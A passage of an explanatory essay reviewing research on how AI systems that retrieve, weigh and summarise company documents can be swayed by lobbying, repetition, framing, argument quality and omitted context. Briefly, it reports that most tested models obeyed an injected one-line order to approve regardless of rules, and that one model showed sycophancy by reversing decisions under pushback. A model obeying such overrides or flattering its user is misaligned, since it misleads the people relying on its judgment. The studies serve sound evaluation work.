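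Milgrom and Roberts give two reasons why executives can't simply ignore lobbying. First, executives depend on other people for information, and those people are often the ones the decision affects. Second, employees won't believe a promise to ignore lobbying. A company may announce that it will promote its most productive worker, but later it will want to promote whoever looks best qualified for the new job. Employees foresee this, so they work on looking qualified.

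Their example of the information problem is the US Congress, which has to rely on the armed forces for facts about military spending. Congress knows that officers may slant these facts, but it can't tell real concern about national security from personal ambition or rivalry between the services. Even if it understood everyone's motives, it would still have to work out what the officers know.

Most of the defences limit contact with decision-makers or their discretion. *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1988) lists three: restricting access to decision-makers, changing the criteria for decisions so that they reward productive work, and paying people in ways that discourage lobbying. It concludes that a well-designed organization uses pay only as a last resort. *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*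 (Milgrom, 1988) recommends limiting managers' discretion above all where a decision matters a great deal to employees and little to the organization. *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices* (Powell, 2012) shows formally that closed doors, rigid rules and gathering information in self-defence can be the best response to lobbying, even though they look inefficient. All of these defences have drawbacks; closed doors, for example, also keep out people with useful information.

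These papers predate AI readers, but their argument suggests two opposite effects. An executive's limited reading time used to discourage lobbying somewhat, since operations knew that few of its 40 pages would reach her. An AI reader will accept any number of pages from any department, so more departments may think it worthwhile to write. But it also makes it easier for her to gather her own information as a defence against lobbying. She can now have a machine go through a supplier's accounts, even if she could never have spared the two days to do it herself. Lobbying becomes less useful to authors only if she uses the AI reader to gather information this way.

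### An assistant that carries reports between colleagues

An AI assistant may also pass information between colleagues who each make their own decisions. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, November 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a firm should design such an assistant when the workers' interests conflict with one another and with the firm's.

Two regional managers are adjusting their plans. Each knows whether local conditions call for more activity or less, and each would like to respond more strongly or more weakly than headquarters would. The assistant holds the company's forecast, which determines the right size of the adjustment. The firm first commits itself to a policy on how much of the forecast to reveal. The assistant then sends both managers the same message about it. Each manager sends back a report that nobody can verify, the assistant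 forwards both reports unchanged, and the managers act. Each tries to keep the following loss as small as possible:

(1 − γ)(*a* − *d*)² + γ(*a* − *a*′)²

Here *a* is his own action, *d* is the action he would prefer, and *a*′ is his colleague's action. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, measures how important coordination is. The firm's loss has a similar form, with the firm's target in place of *d*.

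As long as both managers want to move in the same direction as the firm, they can report local conditions truthfully. Their preferences are harder to learn. A manager who wants a moderate response can gain by claiming to want a strong one, because his colleague will then move towards him. This is more tempting when the forecast is higher. In one example, γ is 0.2 and the forecast lies between 1.01 and 1.35. The managers are honest about their preferences only if they expect a forecast of 1.2 or less.

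In this example, the firm does best when the assistant withholds some detail. If the forecast lies between about 1.10 and 1.30, the assistant gives only that range; otherwise it reveals the exact forecast. The average within the range is 1.2, just low enough for managers to report honestly, so the firm gives up some precision but learns more from them.

When γ is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41, the advice reverses, and the firm does best to reveal the whole forecast and have the managers report facts without preferences. A manager who knows what his colleague wants will accommodate him, and when coordination matters this much, the accommodation pulls both of them away from the firm's target. Even an honest report of preferences can therefore make the firm's results worse. If this carries over to the appliance company, it may help to pass on an engineer's test results without saying which supplier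 the engineer prefers.

Timing can also affect whether people report honestly. In another example, the forecast is between 0 and 2, and the assistant can say only whether it is in the lower or upper half. If the managers hear "lower" before they report, some of them no longer have a reason to be truthful about local conditions. They all have a reason when the message comes after their reports, because they have to allow for both possibilities. An executive could therefore ask operations and finance for their findings before the AI reader sends either of them the sales forecast.

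When coordination matters little, the firm's preferred policy can leave both managers worse off than if they had talked directly, without any forecast. If the managers can refuse to use the assistant, the firm may have to be even vaguer to get their consent.

The gains from clever design are small when interests are roughly aligned. In a calculation with γ = 0.3, revealing the forecast reduces the firm's loss by about 3.3%. Choosing what to reveal reduces it by a further 0.07%, and letting the assistant decide what to forward reduces it by 0.02%. Design matters more when some managers may want the opposite of what the firm wants. With γ = 0.9, choosing what to reveal reduces the firm's loss by 4.9% compared with full disclosure, but raises the managers' average loss by 3.7%.

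All of these results assume that managers are fully rational and settle on the pattern of reporting that suits the firm best, although other patterns are possible. Sinchaisri and Wang point out that a human go-between with the same information and commitments could achieve the same benefits without AI. In the model, the firm has the power to shape what people report because it sets the disclosure policy.

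Even though the assistant in the basic version never loses or distorts a word, the managers still keep things from each other. Accurate processing can't recover what a worker chose not to say. If the memo leaves out the nine failed motors, a perfect summary will too. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* describes the same limit for a chain of instructions, where information left out at one step stays missing at later ones unless someone asks for clarification or brings in further evidence.

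## How an AI reader finds documents and weighs them

The finance department's objection is in a file that the system may search, unlike a test result that nobody wrote down. It can still have no effect on the briefing, because the retrieval software may not select it or the language model may give it little weight compared with 40 pages from operations.

### Splitting, scoring and selecting

If the retrieval software splits documents into 250-word passages and a page has 500 words, the operations memo becomes 80 passages and the finance note becomes two.

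A badly placed split can separate a claim from its reason. The first finance passage might end with the department's preference for Supplier B, and the second might begin, "The loan falls due next March and exceeds the firm's cash." The second passage explains the objection but doesn't name Supplier A, so even if the software selects it, the model may not be able to tell whose loan it is. Many systems let neighbouring passages overlap by a few sentences to reduce this problem.

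The software then scores each passage against the executive's question by comparing their embeddings. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and none of the numbers has a plain meaning on its own, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the first stand for motors and the second for money. The executive asks which supplier should make the company's motors, and the software turns her question into (4, 3), a list of length 5. A passage on the motor tests becomes (1, 0), and the passage on the loan becomes (0, 1). Their cosine similarities to the question are

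tests: (4 × 1 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 1) = 0.8

loan: (4 × 0 + 3 × 1) / (5 × 1) = 0.6

The trade department's threshold of 0.65 would exclude the loan passage. If the executive had asked whether either supplier might run into financial trouble, her question might have become (3, 4), and the two scores would have swapped. She can find the loan by asking about money, but she has little reason to ask until she has read the finance note.

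Many systems pass on a fixed number of top-scoring passages instead of using a threshold. With a limit of five, the ranking for her original question might look like this:

| Rank | Passage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operations: summary and recommendation | 0.86 |
| 2 | Operations: comparison of the two bids | 0.83 |
| 3 | Operations: motor tests | 0.80 |
| 4 | Operations: delivery schedule | 0.78 |
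| 5 | Operations: conclusion, repeating the recommendation | 0.77 |
| 6 | Finance: preference for Supplier B | 0.75 |
| 31 | Finance: Supplier A's loan | 0.60 |

The model would read five passages from operations and none from finance, although the fifth adds nothing to the first. If operations had left out its conclusion, the model would have read finance's preference as the fifth passage, but still not the loan that explains it.

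The more a department writes about a question, the harder it becomes for a single dissent to make the list. Suppose operations has written *n* passages that match the question exactly as well as the one dissenting passage does, so that small accidents of wording decide the order. If the software selects *k* passages and there are more candidates than places, the dissent gets in with probability

*k* / (*n* + 1)

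With five places for retrieved passages, the dissent has a 50% chance of getting one against nine rival passages, 25% against 19, and 12.5% against 39. Operations only has to be thorough to gain this advantage, and doesn't need to write well or know anything about retrieval.

The people who configure the software can remove the advantage. They could limit how many passages come from any one document, or select more passages overall. They could also skip the selection and give the model both documents in full, but a person or an earlier search would still have to identify the finance note as relevant.

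### Which source a model believes

When both sides of a disagreement are in the input, the model's answer depends partly on *source preference*, its tendency to believe one kind of source over another.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured source preference in 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They took fictional people, buildings, companies and events from an existing dataset and altered single details, so that the models couldn't know the right answer from training. Each test showed a model two tables that differed in only one fact, such as a date of birth, and asked which value was correct. The researchers first gave no sources, then attributed one table to, say, a government registry and the other to a social media user, and recorded how far the probability of each answer moved. If a model gave an answer a 50% chance without sources and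 70% once it came from the registry, the source preference was 20 points. They ran every test in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first or last.

All 13 models favoured a fact with a source over the same kind of fact without one. When both facts had sources, government ranked above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

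This study did not compare documents from a finance department with documents from an operations department. If the pattern carries over to company files, an AI reader would give more weight to a document issued in a committee's name than to a note signed by one analyst, even if the analyst knew more. An author could exploit this without deceiving anyone by having a committee adopt the text.

Repetition could overturn the ranking. When the researchers set one government table against two identical tables from different social media users, the models switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 33.9 points. The models were responding far more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it, though a second witness might have been a reasonable basis for switching. When a single table named both users as its sources, the models mostly stayed with the government,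 and the average shift was 6.2 points. When one user's table appeared twice, they switched again, with an average shift of 30.0 points, although nobody else had confirmed its contents.

People make a similar mistake. Schuster and colleagues cite psychological research in which repeating a statement once made it seem more accurate, sometimes even when the source was doubtful. An executive who reads "reliable" on pages 1, 12 and 40 of the operations memo may come to believe it, but she knows she is reading one memo. A model that receives those pages as three separate passages may have only a file name to connect them.

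Ordinary business writing repeats its main point in the summary, body and conclusion, so operations could benefit from the repetition without planning to. The effect may be smaller than in the experiment, though, because the researchers repeated whole tables word for word, while memo writers usually rephrase. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and all date from 2024 or 2025.

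A briefing could avoid the problem by reporting the disagreement and leaving it open. The models seldom left the question open. When the researchers added an option saying that the question couldn't be answered, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, even though nothing in the input could settle the matter.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is not a reliable check either. Schuster and colleagues asked all 13 models directly about credibility, which gave 195 comparisons between the preferences the models stated and those their answers showed. In 139, the stated preference went in the same direction but was stronger. In 38, it went in the opposite direction.

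The researchers tried two remedies. The simpler was an instruction to assess each source's credibility and disregard mere repetition. It helped, but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. The other was to retrain a small model, Gemma 3 4B, so that its answers with a repeated table matched its answers without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this retraining cut the effect of repeating an unsourced claim against a government source from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

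A company that rents its AI reader from a large vendor usually can't retrain it this way. It could instead delete duplicates before they reach the model, which would have solved the problem in the experiment. Schuster and colleagues doubt that this would be as easy with real files, and they warn against deleting duplicates without considering their sources. If the engineer and an outside laboratory both found the motors reliable, deleting one report would remove real confirmation.

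### Claims that a model can only partly check

The model in those experiments had no way to find out who was right, but an AI reader inside a company can often check some claims. It might compare the promised delivery dates with past invoices, though no record would settle whether Supplier A's managers are "highly committed".

Mahmud and colleagues simulated recruitment, insurance and used-car cases in which a sender knew 12 or 24 facts, half of them checkable. The receiver paid for each check and then had to estimate every fact, including those the sender had left out. Five models played both roles against one another.

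The researchers found that models' skill at persuading and skill at judging were "largely inverse". Kimi K2 Thinking was second-best at persuading but second-worst at judging, while Gemini 3 Flash was best at judging but second-worst at persuading. The pattern is loose, since GPT-4.1 mini came last in both and two other models did fairly well in both. Still, companies have reason not to assume that the model that drafts the best memos will also be the best at reading them.

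The receivers' final estimates were about equally accurate, with scores of 0.83 to 0.86 in the smaller games and 0.75 to 0.77 in the larger ones. Their spending on checks differed much more. GPT-4.1 mini spent more than twice as much as any other receiver, which largely explains its poor result. GPT-5 mini doubted true claims more often than the other models did, an error that would hurt honest authors in a company.

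Mahmud and colleagues also varied how much one receiver could verify. Its estimates were best when it could confirm everything the sender disclosed, worse when it could check only some facts, and worst when it could check nothing. It also became more suspicious as checking became harder. So an AI reader with less access to invoices and test logs may also doubt accurate claims that those records don't cover, such as the finance department's warning about the loan.

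Better guidance on when to check claims led to better results without retraining. The researchers worked out which claims the most successful receivers had verified and how much they had spent on checks. They put those figures into the prompt of another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, with a cap on its budget. In the larger games, its spending on checks fell by 18.7% with no loss of accuracy. The gap between its results and the best in the tournament narrowed by 23.6% in those games, but by only 5.1% in the smaller ones. To write such guidance, a company would need a record of past claims and how they turned out.

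### When wording changes the answer

*Framing* means presenting the same facts to favour one judgment. For example, operations can write that 191 of 200 motors ran without a fault, while finance can write that nine failed. Recent studies disagree sharply about how much framing affects language models, largely because they tested them on different kinds of decisions.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) found that vivid accounts of hardship had almost no effect on models' decisions. It tested eight models on cases with written rules from lending, hospital triage and grade appeals. In one case, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, but the rules require at least 680. One version adds a vivid account of hardship and danger, and another adds an equally long passage about something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden. The model should refuse the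 application in both. In a third version the score is 700, and the model should approve it.

Across nine such cases, the emotional stories moved the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The models weren't simply stuck on one answer, because they responded correctly to a change in the facts 82% of the time. Nor did the result depend on telling them to ignore the story. With that instruction removed, the shift was 1.0 point. With the rules against personal stories removed as well, and the story placed among the facts of the case, it was 2.4 points, still statistically indistinguishable from zero. (A blunt one-line order to approve regardless was another matter: seven of the eight models obeyed it.)

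Chun and Elkins estimate that the effect is about a hundredth of its usual size in people, but this ratio is only a rough guide because the human figures come from earlier research on other tasks. Their evidence is weaker for cases without a clear rule. The average shift across three deliberately ambiguous cases was 2.3 points. In one of them, which depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the shift was 8.2 points, but the interval ran from −1.5 to +17.9, so there may be no effect or a large one.

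Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, found that models were much more sensitive to wording when they gave advice. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims, and stated each chance of success in two ways, such as "80% chance of success" and "20% chance of not succeeding". Seven models had to recommend for or against the action or answer "uncertain". The recommendation changed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases. GPT-4o mini changed its recommendation most often (63.3%) and Qwen3-VL-235B least often (21.6%).

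Nearly all of these changes were into or out of "uncertain". The answer flipped between yes and no in only 0.63% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the text mentioned success to "no" when it mentioned failure. Random variation explains only a small part of the changes. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating an identical prompt changed the answer 7.1% of the time, while switching the wording changed it 34.3% of the time.

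The effects were larger when the models had to choose between a sure thing and a gamble. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, November 2026) used scenarios modelled on a classic psychology problem, in which the choice is between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, with nobody saved otherwise. The sure option can also be worded as 400 people dying. All six models chose the sure option less often when the options were worded as losses. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

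In a fourth study, *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral dilemmas, triage decisions, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They changed which values the description emphasized, whether it stressed short-term or long-term consequences, or how vivid it was. On average, the rewrites flipped 28.6% of decisions. Models also change their answers when a text is only paraphrased, so paraphrasing is the useful baseline. In the main tests, on three small models, descriptions that emphasized particular values flipped 36% to 47% of decisions, against 18% to 22% for paraphrases. Vivid descriptions flipped 9% to 17%, no more than paraphrases did.

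These figures are close to a worst case, because Hwang and colleagues aimed each value-laden description at the option the model had not chosen. A writer could do that only after testing the model. Some rewrites also arguably change the facts they were meant to preserve. In one, a post with a "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which a careful reader might take as a different claim about the post.

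| Study | The model's task | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chun and Elkins | Apply a written rule | An emotional story beside the facts | Approval rate moved by −0.1 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Advise for, against or "uncertain" | Chance of success or of failure | 32.4% of recommendations changed, 0.63% reversed |
| Chandramouli and Gernand | Choose a sure thing or a gamble | Outcomes as saved or lost | Gap of 27 to 79 points |
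| Hwang and colleagues | Choose between two defensible options | Values, time horizon or vividness | 28.6% of decisions flipped |

The most important difference is whether the text contains a fact that settles the answer. A credit score of 672 is below a threshold of 680 however sad the story is. In the gamble, the two options save the same number of people on average, so a small influence can decide between them. Another difference is that Chun and Elkins added a story next to the decisive fact without changing it, while Zhang and colleagues, and Chandramouli and Gernand, reworded the fact itself. Vividness had a weak effect in Hwang and colleagues' tests, which fits this explanation because vivid detail also leaves the main considerations unchanged.

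The available answers also matter. Zhang and colleagues' models could answer "uncertain", and mostly did. Chandramouli and Gernand's models had to pick one of two options, so their answers couldn't show uncertainty.

Differences between models explain some of the rest, but it is unclear how much. Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answer without reasoning first. They cite Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik's *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compared 20 models and found that framing affected conversational models but not reasoning models. Reasoning may not offer the same protection when models give advice. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they answer, and each changed about a third of its recommendations in Zhang and colleagues' main test.

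If the appliance company had a rule against suppliers whose debts exceed their cash, either department's writing style would probably make little difference. Choosing between a cheaper supplier and a safer one is closer to the tasks in which framing had large effects. Framing may matter less for the motor tests, however. Zhang and colleagues found that talk of failure raised the models' risk ratings by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. Since 95.5% of the motors ran without a fault, the choice between "191 ran" and "nine failed" might have even less effect than framing did at 80%.

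### Remedies for framing

Zhang and colleagues had the most success with the simplest remedy, which was to rewrite the input so that it always gave the chances of both success and failure. In the three models they tested, this reduced changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves reduced the figure only to 22.8%. Software could rewrite the operations memo in the same way before the model reads it, adding "nine failed" wherever the text has "191 ran".

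It could do so only where the memo gives a number. If the memo describes the engineer's results only as "reliable", there is nothing to restate. Stable advice may also be wrong, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because consistency doesn't show that a recommendation is good.

Reading more helped less reliably. Chandramouli and Gernand let their models read up to four of seven information cards about the options before choosing. GPT-4.1's gap between the two wordings fell from 62 points with no cards to 11 with two and 4 with four. GPT-4o mini's fell from 60 to 36 with two cards, then rose to 66 with four. The improvements are hard to interpret because most of the cards counted against the gamble and may simply have pushed the models towards the safe option, and because adding cards also changed the prompt's format. An AI can read more than an executive, but whether this weakens authors'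 power therefore depends partly on the model.

Hwang and colleagues found that simple prompts meant to increase objectivity made models more sensitive to framing. Their own method, which adjusts a model's internal activity to keep it closer to a stable set of values, reduced how often models' answers flipped. But it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial assistant don't have.

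### The same case with a better advocate

Framing experiments change a sentence or a description and keep the rest fixed, but two departments in a company write whole arguments, and one may argue better. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the quality of the arguments affects a model's decision between them.

They chose 15 court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so that neither side was plainly right. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, then read the facts and one argument from each side and named a winner. Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate should have won about half the time if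 only the case mattered. For two advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* contests, they defined a judge's persuadability as

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

A score of 0 means the advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always won. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the score ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 depending on the judge, so the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, again depending on the judge.

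Some of this is appropriate, because a judge should respond to arguments and a better advocate may notice a point that bears on the case. Suttle and Lillis looked for this effect by giving some advocates the arguments that lawyers had made in the real proceedings. In eight match-ups between a model with these arguments and the same model without them, the model with the arguments won more often every time, with 51% to 68% of the wins. So substance had some effect, though the advantage was statistically significant on its own in only one of the eight.

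Other results are harder to defend as good judgment. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same side. Like the judge models, both rated GPT-5.1 highest as an advocate. The judge models also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. The models may have responded to qualities that trained readers don't value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings aren't a firm standard.

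Whether adding arguments helped depended on the judge. Some judges, including the Qwen models, favoured the advocate who made more separate points, by up to 59% to 41%, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. An operations team that lists 12 reasons for Supplier A might help its case with one AI reader and harm it with another.

Swapping the order of the arguments also changed the winner in 11% to 58% of contests between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Neither advocate controlled the order. In an office system, the retrieval software or the people who configure it would usually set the order, which supports the claim that those people hold some of the power.

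The judge with the 58% figure, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, also had one of the lowest persuadability scores, more because it failed to tell the two arguments apart than because it resisted the better advocate. A company that tested its AI reader only for susceptibility to good writing might mistake this kind of randomness for independent judgment.

Suttle and Lillis did not put the same cases to experienced judges, so it is unknown whether the models were easier to sway than the people they might replace. An executive who reads two memos also tends to side with the better-written one. But she may take into account that operations has a gifted writer, and she can ask finance to explain its position.

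The results changed again when the judges read an argument for only one side. The researchers first had each judge decide without any arguments, then gave it the same facts with a single argument for the side it had decided against. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 changed their decisions in 7% to 19% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 29% or 44%, depending on how much it reasoned. The remaining 12 set-ups, all open-weight or small commercial models, did so in 70% to 93%.

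Showing an AI judge its own earlier decision along with the opposing argument made some models hold firm, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 change its answer far more often, in 55% to 66% of cases instead of 11% to 18%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is addressing them. An executive would create much the same situation if an AI recommended Supplier B and she then pasted in a rebuttal from operations.

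The model also reads only one side when the search returns five documents and the finance note ranks sixth. In that case, the company's choice of model could matter as much as anything operations wrote.

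## What summaries keep and what they drop

Even if the search finds both supplier documents, the AI reader still has to reduce 41 pages to half a page. The briefing can mislead the executive by what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true. A good briefing would lead her to the same decision as reading the documents.

### Measuring a changed decision

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) say a summary has high *information fidelity* if it supports the same decision as its source. A *decision flip* occurs when the decision based on the summary differs from the one based on the full source.

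They tested summaries of documents that companies publish for investors. A language model read each text and estimated the probability that the company's shares would return less than −5% over the next quarter, more than +5%, or something in between. The most probable outcome counted as its decision. For *N* documents,

flip rate = (number of documents whose decision changed) / *N*

The flip rate misses shifts that are too small to change the decision. The researchers measured these with the total variation distance. If *p*(*v*) is the probability of option *v* after reading the source and *q*(*v*) is its probability after reading the summary, the distance is half the sum of the differences:

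*d*(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|

It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. With invented numbers for the supplier decision, it works like this:

| Decision | After the full documents | After the briefing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Supplier B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Ask for more information | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

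The differences add up to 0.30, so the distance is 0.15, and the decision flips from Supplier B to Supplier A. If the briefing had produced 0.40, 0.42 and 0.18 instead, the distance would be 0.05 and Supplier B would still be ahead.

The study covered companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms, over three quarters of fiscal 2025. It used 300 sections from quarterly filings in which management discusses the company's results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, where executives take questions from investors. Each summary had 20 bullet points and was about 4% as long as its source. Two decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, read every text three times.

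When GPT-5.4 mini simply picked the 20 most important facts, its summaries flipped 31.5% of decisions on filings and 24.9% on earnings calls. Some of these flips were due to random variation, since the decision models also changed 7.0% of their decisions on filings and 5.7% on calls when they reread the full documents. The average distance for filings was 0.153 with summaries and 0.050 with rereading. Three other summarizers also produced more than twice as many flips as rereading.

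In a smaller test that allowed longer summaries, with up to 40 bullet points, the probabilities stayed closer to those from the source, but the flip rate was still well above the rate for rereading.

The decision-makers in this study were models, so these rates can't be applied directly to an executive. A human analyst might sense that something is missing and open the filing, or might trust a tidy summary more than a model does.

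### The loss of caveats and comparisons

Lee and colleagues split each filing into single facts and sorted them into three kinds to find out what the summaries had lost. Headline facts carry the main message, such as a rise in sales. Context facts affect how to read a headline, such as the size of last year's rise or the fact that this one came from a single large order. The third kind is boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries.

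The researchers then added the missing context facts to the summaries that had flipped a decision. This restored the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. Missing context therefore seems to explain some of the flips, but most persisted even with the context added. The gap was smaller for earnings calls, where the summaries had kept more of the context (33% compared with 19% to 27%).

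In one example, the defence company Lockheed Martin's management said on a call that its opportunity in Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, was fluid and impossible to quantify yet. It also warned that recent charges on older programmes didn't rule out further problems. GPT-5.4 mini's summary presented Golden Dome as one of two main sources of new growth and left out the warning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's summary included both qualifications. One of the decision models was neutral about the shares when given the transcript or DeepSeek's summary, but predicted they would rise when given GPT-5.4 mini's.

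The same could happen with the motor tests. Suppose operations had written on its first page that the motors are reliable under normal conditions and that nine of 200 failed. The briefing might keep "reliable" but drop the condition and the failures, which would benefit operations even though it had reported both.

Lost context can also hurt the author. A briefing that mentioned the nine failures, but not that six happened in one possibly faulty test chamber, would make Supplier A look worse than the full memo does. The flips in the study also went in both directions, although management wrote every filing and presumably wanted to look good.

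### Why summarizers tilt differently

Whether a summary made the decision models more optimistic or more pessimistic about a company depended partly on which model wrote it. On average, summaries from two different models led to the same decision for only about 75% of documents. Part of this disagreement is random variation, since a decision model made the same decision only about 90% of the time when it reread the same source.

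The rest of the difference between summaries comes from which facts each model selects. A long filing has no single correct summary, and two models that rank different facts among the 20 most important will produce different pictures of the company without either making a false statement. A model that ranks sales growth above the cost of debt, for example, will tend to produce more favourable summaries. The study shows that the models' selections differ, but it doesn't identify what in their training causes this.

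This supports the claim that power goes to whoever configures the AI reader. An IT team could change the recommendation in a substantial share of cases by choosing one model over another, although it would have to test the models on similar decisions to know which way the recommendations would shift.

### Two remedies and their limits

One remedy changed only the instructions. The summarizer still wrote 20 bullet points, but it had to keep the comparison, caveat or offsetting fact that gave each point its meaning. This reduced flips on filings to 21.2%, but the reduction on earnings calls was small and not statistically significant.

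In the other remedy, two different models each wrote a summary under these instructions. An AI agent then searched the source for the points on which the summaries disagreed and chose the one that overstated less. The agent could not edit the summary it chose, because in early trials its edits tended to damage the context. The flip rate on filings was 19.5%, not significantly different from the rate with the new instructions alone.

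| What the decision model read | Flips, filings | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two models' plain summaries, merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Summary that keeps context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, checked against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The new instructions stated what decision the reader would make and called for a summary that preserved the direction of the evidence. An office AI that condenses a memo as soon as it arrives may have no information about how the memo will be used. The executive might therefore get a better briefing if she stated the decision she faces instead of just asking for a summary.

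A flip is not always a mistake. Lee and colleagues also tried the second remedy in a commercial system that forecasts share returns. Its forecasts were worse with plain summaries than with the full documents, but better with the checked summaries, which raised the forecasts' correlation with actual returns by 8.3%. A good summary may remove distractions as well as evidence. Information fidelity measures a summary's agreement with its source, which may itself be misleading.

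### Minority opinions in public consultations

The supplier documents contain opposing views from two departments, but each filing gives only one company's account. Research on public debate is better evidence of whose view a summary keeps.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarized opinions on ten questions about topics including tariffs, tipping and health care. 300 Americans wrote answers to each question. The researchers trained a small model to score the summaries from 0 to 1. They trained it on 3,600 evaluations by other people, who each wrote their own opinion and then rated how well a summary represented it.

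The study defined minorities in two ways. For two of the questions, it asked 1,000 new participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. It also used embeddings to find opinions that were unlike others with the same stance or topic. The two groups shared less than 10% of their members. People who felt they were in a minority often expressed fairly common views, but hesitantly. People with unusual arguments, such as one who welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race, typically didn't think they were in one.

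The summaries represented people who described themselves as a minority, and unusual opinions, less well. For self-described minorities, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. For unusual opinions, the gap averaged 0.036 across all ten questions, about 34 times the gap for opinions picked at random. This gap ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models.

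These gaps are modest, but the best and worst of the 18 models were also only 0.05 to 0.1 apart on this measure. The scoring is a larger concern, because the small model's ratings agreed only moderately with people's, and it may have scored unusual opinions lower regardless of what the summaries contained. That would also make the gap look similar across all the summarizers.

The finance note is like the unusual opinions, because it bases its argument on a loan, while most of what the AI reader has about the two suppliers concerns motors and delivery. If finance also writes cautiously, it may be at the same disadvantage as the hesitant participants.

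### Speakers left out of parliamentary summaries

A public consultation may contain the same view hundreds of times, so a summary can represent someone without including their words. In a parliamentary debate, it also matters who said what. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates, with 1,242 speeches in total.

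They tested for two biases. Inclusion bias is leaving some groups of speakers out of summaries more than others. Hallucination bias is attributing things to speakers that they didn't say, more often for some groups than others. To measure both, they had a separate model try to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, which was impossible if the summary had left the speaker out. They then used software to compare each reconstruction with the actual speech.

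Standard measures of summary quality can miss such omissions. The researchers illustrated this with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money and Ringo would rather buy pastries. On a widely used similarity measure, a faithful summary scored 0.79, one that left out Ringo scored 0.71 and an accurate paraphrase that included everyone scored 0.62. A company that tested its AI reader with this measure might prefer a briefing that left out the finance department's objection to one that paraphrased it.

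In the real debates, the summaries generally covered speakers in the middle worst. The two Claude models covered early speakers best. Two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured the last speakers and left out many in the middle completely. GPT-5 came closest to covering all speakers equally. The study's regression results for Claude Sonnet 4 imply an average score of about 0.46 for the opening speech, 0.18 for one in the middle and 0.22 for the last.

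An instruction to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this pattern, but dividing the work into steps did. The model first summarized each speech separately, noting the issue, position, arguments and proposals. It then combined the notes by type and wrote the final summary from them. For Claude Sonnet 4, the regression results imply that the score for a speech in the middle rose to about 0.26 and the score for the opening speech fell to 0.38, so the gap narrowed partly because early speakers scored lower.

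The Claude models' summaries still covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others, and so did Phi-4's once the new method had reduced its bias towards the last speakers. The difference came mainly from which points the summaries included, rather than from invented content. Speakers of less widely used languages were also covered less accurately, even when the model worked from official English translations, though errors in those translations may be partly responsible.

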